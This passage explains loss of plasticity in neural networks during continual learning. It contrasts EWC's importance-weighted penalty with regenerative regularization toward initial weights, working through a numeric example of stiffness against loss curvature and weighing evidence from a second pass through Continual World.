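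### Stiffness and the loss of plasticity

Networks can also become worse at learning during long training, even without a penalty. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) cites earlier work that identified unlimited weight growth as one of the main causes. It proposes scaling the weights down to keep them close to their initial size.

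An importance penalty could help maintain plasticity because it keeps important weights from moving far, but not reliably, because it acts on the wrong weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes a penalty very similar to EWC's, except that it treats all weights equally and pulls them toward their initial random values. It is meant to reset weights that contribute little.

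Suppose this penalty has a stiffness of 0.1. If the current task's loss has a curvature of 10 with respect to a weight, that weight stays within 1% of its optimum. If the curvature is only 0.01, the weight moves 91% of the way back to its initial value, where it may be useful again. EWC does nearly the reverse, holding important weights in place and letting unimportant ones drift. The values EWC pulls weights toward also change after every task, so even a protected weight can grow a little each time.

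The second pass through *Continual World* offers some evidence that penalties worsen loss of plasticity. Even the unprotected network learned more slowly the second time, and Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as one reason. EWC's larger drop could mean that it lost more plasticity, but stiffness alone would have the same effect. Training both networks on an unfamiliar task with no penalty would separate the two explanations, because stiffness disappears with the penalty, while a network that has lost plasticity would still learn slowly.
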